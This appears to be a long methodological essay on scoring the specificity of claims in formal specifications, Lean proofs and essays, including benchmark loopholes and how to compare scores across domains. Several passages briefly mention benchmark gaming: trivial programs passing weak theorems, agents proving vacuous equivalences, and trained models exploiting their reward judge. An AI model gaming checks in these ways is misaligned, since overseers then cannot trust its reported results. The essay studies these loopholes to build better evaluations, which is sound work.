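| Request to GPT-4 | Postconditions that were correct | Wrong programs that correct postconditions rejected |
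|---|---|---|
| General | 63% | 85% |
| Simple | 77% | 52% |

The result resembles backoff in prose, since the simpler postconditions were right more often but rejected fewer wrong programs. Endres and colleagues also sorted 900 of the simple ones by what they checked. Almost half included a check on the output's type, such as whether it was a whole number, and these rejected only 27% of wrong programs on average. Only 17.5% required part of the output to equal a calculated value, but these rejected 89% on average.

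These scores depended on the choice of wrong programs. Some were GPT-3.5's failed attempts at correct programs, and others came from prompts that asked for an error. The 900 postconditions rejected 46% of all the wrong programs on average, but only 32% of those with accidental errors. Deliberate errors were apparently easier to detect, so a benchmark that relies on them will make specifications look stronger than they are.

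*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that models given both a description and an incorrect program sometimes wrote specifications that were weak, repeated the program's error, or failed to expose the conflict between the description and the program.

### Benchmarks of verified code

Newer benchmarks require a model to write a specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Some require only a few properties, which a trivial program can satisfy. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an earlier benchmark, FVAPPS. The task is to find the least money needed to win every vote in an election, where each voter can be won over either with money or by first winning enough other people's votes. A program that always returns 0 satisfies all four theorems the benchmark requires.

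To close this loophole, Thakur and colleagues wrote a full reference specification for each of 161 tasks and kept it hidden. The model has to write its own specification and then prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. This is a strict test of strength, because a specification that allows even one extra output is not equivalent.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares models' specifications with a reference specification for each of 189 tasks, using tests when it can't find a proof. One task is to remove the item at position 2, counting from 0, so that [1,2,3,4,5] becomes [1,2,4,5]. The tests include the wrong outputs [1,2,4], [2,2,4,5] and [1,2,4,4]. Each breaks a different part of the reference specification, so a model's specification that accepts one of them is probably missing the part that output breaks.

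Ye and colleagues call a postcondition "sound" if it accepts only correct outputs and "complete" if it accepts every correct output. Lahiri swaps the two terms, so the strength of a postcondition is called "soundness" in the first paper and "completeness" in the second.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses mutated programs to produce ten wrong outputs for each of 164 tasks. A language model tries to prove in Rocq that a specification accepts the correct outputs, and then that it accepts a wrong one. If the second proof succeeds, the specification is too weak.

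| Study | What a specification has to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Match the reference, by proof or by tests | 52.3% |
| Thakur and colleagues | Be provably equivalent to the reference | 1.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Provably accept correct outputs, and not provably accept wrong ones | 28.05% |

The figures are low partly because proofs are difficult. When Yang and colleagues tested their own human-written specifications, the best model could prove for only 50 of the 164 (30.5%) that the specification accepted every correct output. A result of 28% is therefore close to what careful experts would have got.

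The CLEVER figure is also out of date. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents on the benchmark. The best one, based on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote specifications that were provably equivalent to the reference for 67 of the 161 tasks (41.6%). The best result on the full sequence of specification, program and proofs rose from 1 task in 2025 to 59.

Errors in the benchmark caused most of the remaining failures. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 15 tasks, the reference had "P and Q" where it needed "if P, then Q". For example, "the input is positive and the output is its square root" is impossible to satisfy when the input is −4, while "if the input is positive, the output is its square root" allows any output for −4.

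The agents often proved programs correct against these faulty references, in 24 to 34 tasks depending on the agent. This happened more often when the error had made the reference weaker. A successful proof therefore didn't reveal the error. Comparing two specifications for the same task exposed far more errors.

Even the equivalence test can be vacuous. CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both, so any two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent, even if they describe unrelated tasks. An agent produced two equivalence proofs of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring a working program for each specification, which would rule out such cases.

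The agents judged nearly all of their own specifications to be valid readings of the task, with the best agent reaching 98.8%. Sosso and colleagues inspected that agent's work and found it reliable, but this is weaker evidence than an equivalence proof. For 13 tasks with no error in the reference, the English description had more than one defensible reading, and the best agent never matched the reading used in the reference. Choosing which formal statement to write still requires interpretation, even though each statement has only one meaning.

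### Theorems that are empty or have changed

Mathematicians who translate theorems into Lean face the same problem. The checker confirms that the proof fits the formal statement, but can't tell whether that statement matches the original theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the extreme value theorem, which *The Faithfulness Gap* states as "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A compact set of real numbers is one that is bounded and includes its own boundary points, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1. Here are three possible translations in plain words:

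| Translation | Result |
|---|---|
| A non-empty compact set has a point where the function is at least as large as at every other point. | Faithful |
| The same, without "non-empty". | False, because the empty set has no points |
| For every point in the set, some point has a value at least as large. | Trivially true, because each point can be compared with itself |

The third translation differs from the first only in the order of "every" and "some", but it rules out nothing. Lean would accept a proof of it as readily as a proof of the real theorem. The error can spread when mathematicians add such a statement to a shared library and others rely on it.

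A theorem is also empty if its assumptions contradict each other, because any conclusion then follows. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a case from a reference work on mathematical functions. Someone had translated the formal version back into English, and a judge had found it faithful to the original. A later review of the proof showed that two of the assumptions could not both be true.

That case led to an automatic test, in which a program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. A simpler test checks whether Lean's basic automatic methods can prove the theorem in one step. This test will sometimes flag short theorems with real content, but the developers accept these false alarms to miss fewer empty statements.

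Neither test detects a theorem that has content but differs from the original. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a competition problem that requires "a possible solution", while the formal version requires an additional one. Both versions are correct and provable.

*AIProver* (2026) handles such cases by having a model go through the English theorem one clause at a time and find the part of the formal statement that expresses it. The model then checks the formal statement for anything the English doesn't contain, such as an extra assumption. This second check matters for specificity because an extra assumption makes a theorem apply to fewer cases, just as adding "in Norway" weakens "all ravens are black".

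### What "clearly" can hide

Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps they consider obvious, often marking the omission with "clearly". For example, a proof might state that a closed loop that never crosses itself clearly divides the plane into an inside and an outside. This is true and very specific, but it is famously difficult to prove, and scoring only the conclusion would not reveal the missing steps.

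The evaluator should therefore record the inference as a separate claim, as with causes and conditions in essays. "This follows from the Jordan curve theorem" names a result that a reader can look up and compare with the step, while "this clearly follows" only asserts that some reason exists. Someone other than the author can check whether the omission matters by trying to write the missing step. "Clearly" was fair if the step takes one line, but if a competent reader can't supply it, the proof has a gap, even if the conclusion is true.

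In Lean, an author can mark an unfinished step with the placeholder "sorry", but Ye and colleagues count any proof that contains one as a failure. Translating an informal proof into Lean therefore exposes every gap, but the translator may fill a gap that the original author never noticed. The checker then confirms the translator's proof instead of the author's.

### The scandal of deduction

Theorems pose a theoretical problem for measuring specificity. A theorem is true in every possible situation, so its probability is 1, and both cont and inf are 0. The conclusion of a valid deduction likewise adds no information to the premises, because they already exclude every situation in which it would be false. "8,051 = 83 × 97" therefore scores 0 on both measures, as does "8,051 = 8,051".

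The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction". As de Araújo (2014) notes in *Semantic information and artificial intelligence*, the result is a scandal mainly because people do get information by deducing things.

One reply is to accept a score of zero for theorems. Carnap and Bar-Hillel had in mind an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics and so would learn nothing from a theorem. This is consistent, but it gives every theorem the same score.

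Hintikka replied by distinguishing two kinds of information. Depth information counts only the situations that are really possible, so deduction can't increase it. Surface information also counts situations whose contradictions are still hidden, and deduction increases it by exposing them. Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected that both measures still give zero to every truth of the logic of "and", "or" and "not", although some of these truths are very hard to recognize. They proposed grading deductions by how deeply a reasoner has to nest temporary assumptions to reach the conclusion.

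In another reply, *A quantitative approach to semantic informativity* (2014) requires information to be true, complex and relevant, which allows some complicated tautologies to be informative. A text score based on this seems easy to exploit, because a writer could raise it by stating a simple fact in a complicated way.

To get the most usable score, the evaluator applies Hintikka's insight to the reference class and counts the answers that a typical reader can't yet exclude, even though logic excludes all but one. Suppose the question is "What is the smallest prime factor of 8,051?" If 8,051 isn't prime, its smallest prime factor is one of the 24 primes up to 89. If it is prime, the answer is 8,051 itself, so there are 25 possible answers.

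| Claim | Answers left | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,051 is either prime or not prime. | 25 | 0 |
| 8,051 is not prime. | 24 | 0.06 |
| The smallest prime factor of 8,051 is 83. | 1 | 4.64 |

The scores are calculated as if the answers were equally likely, and they depend on what the reader already knows. A reader who notices that 8,051 is odd can rule out one answer. The scores measure only the answer, not the work behind it. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit for a reader who had no idea what it would be, whether the proof takes a line or 200 pages.

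An evaluator usually can't list the possible answers for a general theorem, so it has to rate directly how many serious possibilities the theorem excludes. Entailment tests catch errors in ordinary ratings, but they don't work here because every theorem trivially entails every other. The evaluator can instead check whether one theorem is a special case of another. For example, the extreme value theorem for all compact sets covers more than the version for intervals, so it should score at least as high.

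Specifications largely avoid this problem. Logic determines whether a fixed program meets its specification, but the specification is a condition on outputs, and different programs give different outputs. Counting the outputs it excludes therefore gives a meaningful score without assuming anything about what the reader knows.

### The prose around code and proofs

Programs and proofs come with a lot of ordinary writing. Endres and colleagues cite a study that found documentation in 98% of more than 20,000 software projects, and another in which over 20% of the non-blank lines in popular projects contained comments. Mathematical papers have introductions and claims about why a result matters. All of this text can be as vague as an essay:

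| Sentence | Specificity | Checkability |
|---|---|---|
| This function handles edge cases gracefully. | 1 | 1 |
| For an empty list, this function returns 0 instead of stopping with an error. | 5 | 5 |
| Our theorem opens up new directions for research. | 1 | 1 |
| Our theorem drops the assumption, made in all earlier versions, that the function is smooth. | 4 | 4 |

Even a short technical description can be ambiguous. Endres and colleagues and Lahiri both discuss a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one reader would expect [1,2,3,4], which keeps one copy of the 2, and another would expect [1,3,4], which drops both. An evaluator can test a comment by checking it against two programs that give different outputs for the same input, much as a disputed case tests a philosophical claim. If the comment fits both programs, it doesn't specify which output is correct.

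TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, uses this idea while a model is writing code. It finds inputs for which the model's candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small, but it suggests that a few concrete outputs can resolve ambiguities in a description.

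A summary of verified code can claim more than the proof established, and readers may believe the claim because the code was formally verified. For example, a summary of the ladder program might describe it as "formally verified to calculate the minimum number of extra rungs". That sentence would score high for specificity, but the proof established only that the answer is never negative. The evaluator should split the summary into claims, as with any other prose, and compare each one with what the specification requires.

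## Comparing scores between domains

Suppose a model's essays average 2.2 for specificity on the five-point scale and its proofs average 4.7, while people's essays average 2.8 and their proofs 4.8. The gap is 2.5 points for the model and 2.0 for people, so most of the model's gap comes from the kind of text rather than the writer. It doesn't show that the model is much better at being specific about mathematics than about anything else.

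Scores from different domains are hard to compare, partly because their reference classes differ. An essay claim that scores 4 rules out most of the serious answers to an open question, such as how to manage people who work from home, while a specification that scores 4 rules out most of the possible outputs of a program, such as one that sorts a list. There is no common unit for measuring both the answers and the outputs.

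The two kinds of text also score near opposite ends of the scale. A ceiling or floor effect occurs when a scale is so easy or so hard that many people get the maximum or minimum score (Wang and Li, 2025, *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*). Many essay claims already score 1, so making them vaguer can't lower their scores, and many claims in proofs score 5, so a slightly stronger theorem can't score higher. A lenient judge can also create a ceiling. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that two judge models gave average ratings between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to the worse answer in each pair.

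Finally, splitting text into claims produces different units in different domains. An essay yields generalizations that mostly stand alone, while a proof yields steps that depend on each other, many of them routine algebra. Their average scores therefore summarize different kinds of claims.

### Measurement invariance

Scores have what psychologists call measurement invariance when the same score stands for the same thing in each group, and that is missing here. A survey question can lack it too. Suppose people in two towns rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7, and people in one town avoid the ends of any scale out of modesty. Two equally satisfied people might then answer 7 and 5, and comparing the towns' averages would suggest a difference in happiness that doesn't exist.

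Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a formal definition that dates from 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score, ξ is the quality it is supposed to measure, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. If a proof and a text from another domain rule out equally much, their expected scores should be the same.

Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) report in *Measurement Invariance*, a standard overview, that strict invariance rarely holds. In one study they describe, soldiers filled in the same post-traumatic stress questionnaire before and after serving in Afghanistan or Iraq. The level of stress at which soldiers moved from one answer to the next had shifted, so the two sets of scores were almost impossible to compare. The researchers suggested treating them as measures of two separate things.

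Researchers usually test for invariance in three stages, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What it requires | How it could fail between essays and proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items measure the quality in both groups. | Concreteness is useful for scoring advice but not mathematics. |
| Metric | Each item contributes equally in both groups. | A number adds a lot to an essay claim and little to an equation full of numbers. |
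| Scalar | Equal quality gives equal scores in both groups. | A judge gives formal notation an extra point for looking exact. |

Scores can't be compared if the configural level fails, as *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains. An average that includes concreteness fails at this level, which is another reason to keep the three scores separate. The metric level can fail even between two kinds of prose. Shaib and colleagues found that the number of faults editors highlighted correlated with a verdict of "slop" at 0.70 in news articles but 0.51 in short answers. Yeomans similarly needed separate models to score advice and descriptions.

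The score also has to work the same way for people and models, and similar averages don't prove that it does. Sühr and colleagues give the example of personality questionnaires, where some items are scored in reverse, so a model that gives every item the same answer can score near the middle of the scale, where human averages often are. Similarly, a judge that gives every claim a 3 would make any two writers look equal.

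A practical check is to replace some claims with vaguer versions in four sets of texts (people's essays, the model's essays, people's proofs and the model's proofs) and compare how much the scores fall. If removing a date and an amount lowers the score by 1.2 points in people's essays but 0.5 in the model's, the score is not invariant even within essays. A formal test of invariance is much more thorough, but it needs a large sample of writers from a stable population. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, doubts that language models form such a population, because companies release them selectively and replace them quickly.

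### Raw and standardized gaps

To allow for the different spreads of scores, an evaluator can divide each gap by the standard deviation among people:

standardized gap = (people's average − model's average) / people's standard deviation

With invented numbers, the comparison looks like this:

| Text | People's average | Standard deviation | Model's average | Raw gap | Standardized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
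| Essays | 2.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Proofs | 4.8 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The model's raw score trails a typical person's by six times as much in essays, but its standardized score trails by the same amount in both domains.

The disagreement arises because the answer depends on the scale. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h and from 60 to 70 km/h are equal changes in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second only about 14. Whenever one group scores higher than the other in both conditions, and both groups score higher in the same condition, some stretching of the scale can make the gap between the groups equal in both conditions.

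The logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), is a common way to stretch a bounded scale, where p is how far along the scale a score lies, as a fraction. It spreads out scores near the ends. On the logit scale, the essay gap is 0.65 and the proof gap is 0.43, so the ratio is 1.5 rather than 6 or 1. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) reports simulations in which transformed data generally gave the best results, but only if the transformation suited the kind of ceiling. An evaluator seldom knows which kind applies.

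The proof gap might also be only rater noise. In a proof with 20 claims, rating two of them 4 instead of 5 lowers the average by 0.1. The standard deviation among people is just as small. If rating the same proof twice typically moves its average by 0.1, that standard deviation may reflect the raters' inconsistency rather than differences between people. The standardized gap would then compare the model with rater noise.

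A ceiling distorts the standard deviation too. In a simulation in *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort*, cutting off the top of the test scores badly biased the variance. If a ceiling halves the standard deviation and the raw gap stays the same, the standardized gap doubles. Rater noise increases the standard deviation, which makes the standardized gap look smaller.

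Collecting more texts reduces random noise but not a consistent bias. With 40 texts from each group and equal spreads, both gaps would be about 4.5 standard errors, too large to be likely from random noise alone. But if the judge gave human-written text an extra 0.1 points for its style, that bias would account for the whole gap in proofs and only a sixth of the gap in essays. The evaluator should therefore report the raw gap, the standardized gap and the variation between repeated ratings of the same text.

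A reversal would be much better evidence of a difference between domains. If the model scored above people in proofs but below them in essays, rescaling the scores could not remove the difference without changing the order of the averages, although a biased judge could still have caused it.

### Four ways to make the comparison fairer

The most obvious remedy is to score each text against good human texts of the same kind. This removes whatever makes essays in general score lower than proofs. Comparison with humans is less common than one might expect. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found that 146 papers compared results with human performance and 305 did not.

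An evaluator can use a weak human text and a strong one as fixed points. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescales benchmark results in this way, though with other models as the fixed points. If f is the weak text's score and h is the strong text's:

rescaled score = (s − f) / (h − f)

If the weak and strong essays score 1.6 and 3.6, the model's 2.2 becomes 0.30. If the weak and strong proofs score 4.5 and 4.9, its 4.7 becomes 0.50. But if the strong essay scored 2.8 instead, the essay result would also be 0.50, and the difference between domains would disappear. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that, when a judge compares every model with one reference model, the choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of judge. A very strong reference wins most comparisons, so the results do little to distinguish the other models. The standard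 for "good" may also differ between domains, since a journal rejects a proof with a gap more readily than a magazine rejects a vague essay.

Another remedy is to write several versions of one passage, from vague to specific, and find where the model's version falls among them. For an essay, the versions might range from "check-ins can help remote teams" to "weekly check-ins help most remote teams finish projects sooner". For code, they might range from a specification that requires only the right length of output to one that allows a single output. The evaluator knows the correct order in advance, so they can also test the judge by checking whether it ranks the versions correctly. However, the size of each step is arbitrary, so two texts that both land on the third of five steps in their own series aren't necessarily equally specific.

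The judge also needs the same kind of reference material in both domains. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated known correct and known incorrect answers on a five-point scale. The average ratings for the two groups were 1.59 points apart when the judges didn't have the correct answer, and 3.30 points apart when they did. Code often comes with tests or a reference solution, but essays seldom do, so a judge may separate good code from bad more sharply than good essays from bad for that reason alone.

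Comparing the formal and prose parts of one document keeps the writer, the subject and the occasion the same. If a model proves a precise theorem and then writes that it "opens up new directions for research", the vagueness probably isn't due to ignorance of the theorem. But the two parts have different purposes. An introduction is supposed to be general, and Lean will reject a badly formed theorem but not an introduction that makes no specific claims. People's introductions are also vaguer than their theorems, so the evaluator should measure how much specificity drops between the two parts in human documents and compare the model's drop with that.

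The last option is to score only claims of a type found in both domains, which avoids comparing opinions with steps in a proof. Conditional claims are a good candidate, such as "if the list is empty, the function returns 0" in documentation and "if your manager is away, ask the deputy" in advice. But if conditionals make up 40% of the claims in the documentation and 5% of those in the essays, the scores leave out 95% of the claims in the essays. The shortage of conditionals may be what makes the essays empty, so the evaluator should report the share of claims that are conditional as well as their average score.

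Comparing parts of one document is probably the best of these remedies for studying why a model writes vaguely, provided human-written documents serve as the baseline. The series of versions is better for checking whether the judge works equally well in both domains. Under any of these remedies, a score on one kind of text still can't substitute for a score on another. Even across prose tasks, VeriScore's ranking of models changed.

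### Three explanations for the same gap

If a model scores lower than people on essays but not on proofs, and the difference remains after these checks, it shows where the model's writing needs work but not why. The model may not understand the subjects of its essays, its training may have rewarded only work that a program can check, or the measure may still favour one kind of text.

There is some evidence for missing understanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to use the same concepts when classifying, writing or editing examples. Such a model could easily write a fluent essay that only defines concepts. But a poor answer doesn't prove that the understanding is absent. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a language model contains many mechanisms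 working in parallel, and that others can override a sound one. A good answer doesn't prove understanding either, because it may depend on shortcuts.

The training explanation starts from the fact that no program can verify an essay. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models optimized for writing without a verifier tend to produce fluent but low-quality text. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, provide more direct evidence. They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only where the prompts came from and whether the reward came from a verifier that checked the final answer or from a reward model trained on human preferences.

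| Prompts | Reward | Maths accuracy | Win rate in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Competition maths | Verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Competition maths | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects | Verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Open-ended chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

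Maths accuracy hardly depended on the prompts or the reward, while conversation quality depended on both. Training only on checkable work did not make conversation worse, but other training made it much better. A model trained only on checkable work could therefore score lower on essays even if a different reward would bring out the ability it seems to lack.

However, the win rate measures a judge model's preference, not specificity. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed that judges and reward models can prefer vague answers, so the copy with the highest win rate might write the vaguest essays. Someone would have to score the essays claim by claim to find out.

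### A design that would separate the explanations

The experiment needs one model, about 50 essay questions and 50 tasks that call for a proof or verified code, and people who answer the same questions. It includes four tests, and the explanations predict different results:

| Test | Missing understanding | Training reward | The measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for sharper claims and check them against sources. | Sharper, but more are false | Sharper and still supported | People notice the change, but the score barely moves |
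| Ask the model to apply its claims to new disputed cases. | Often fails | Usually succeeds | Usually succeeds |
| Train copies with a reward for specific, supported claims in essays. | Little improvement on new topics | Clear improvement on new topics | The score rises, but people see no improvement |
| Have the judge compare original claims with vaguer versions. | Equally accurate in both domains | Equally accurate in both domains | Less accurate in essays |

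The evaluator should first test whether the judge can tell original claims from vaguer versions of them, because scores from a judge that fails this test can't settle any other question. If the judge picks the sharper version 95% of the time in proofs and 70% in essays, the evaluator should improve the judge before looking in the model for causes of a score difference between the two domains.

The easiest way to test the model itself is to ask it for sharper claims. If its essays' score rises from 2.2 to 3.0 while the share of supported claims stays near 90%, the model could already supply the details but left them out. If the share falls to 60%, it probably made up the details it added. The test can't show that training caused the general writing, because a model might also write generally when it predicts that readers want an overview.

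Training copies of the model with different rewards tests the cause directly. Yin and colleagues did not train a copy on chat prompts with a verifier, because chat prompts have no reference answers. A reward for specific, supported claims could be a rough substitute for the verifier. All the copies should train on the same essay questions, with no new source material, so that only the reward differs. People and a judge not used in training should then score the essays, since the copies may learn to exploit the judge that rewarded them.

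The amount of training needed also helps show what the model learned. If a few hundred questions without answers are enough to make essays on unrelated topics more specific, the training is unlikely to have taught the model those topics. A slow improvement would be harder to interpret, because the model might be gaining understanding as well as changing its habits.

More than one explanation may be partly right, and to see how much each contributes, the evaluator has to give people the same instructions as the model. For example, asking for sharper claims might raise the scores of the model's essays from 2.2 to 2.6 and people's from 2.8 to 3.0, without making either less accurate. The gap would shrink from 0.6 to 0.4, so about a third of it came from how the model responds to an ordinary request. The evaluator would need the disputed cases and the trained copies to explain the rest.
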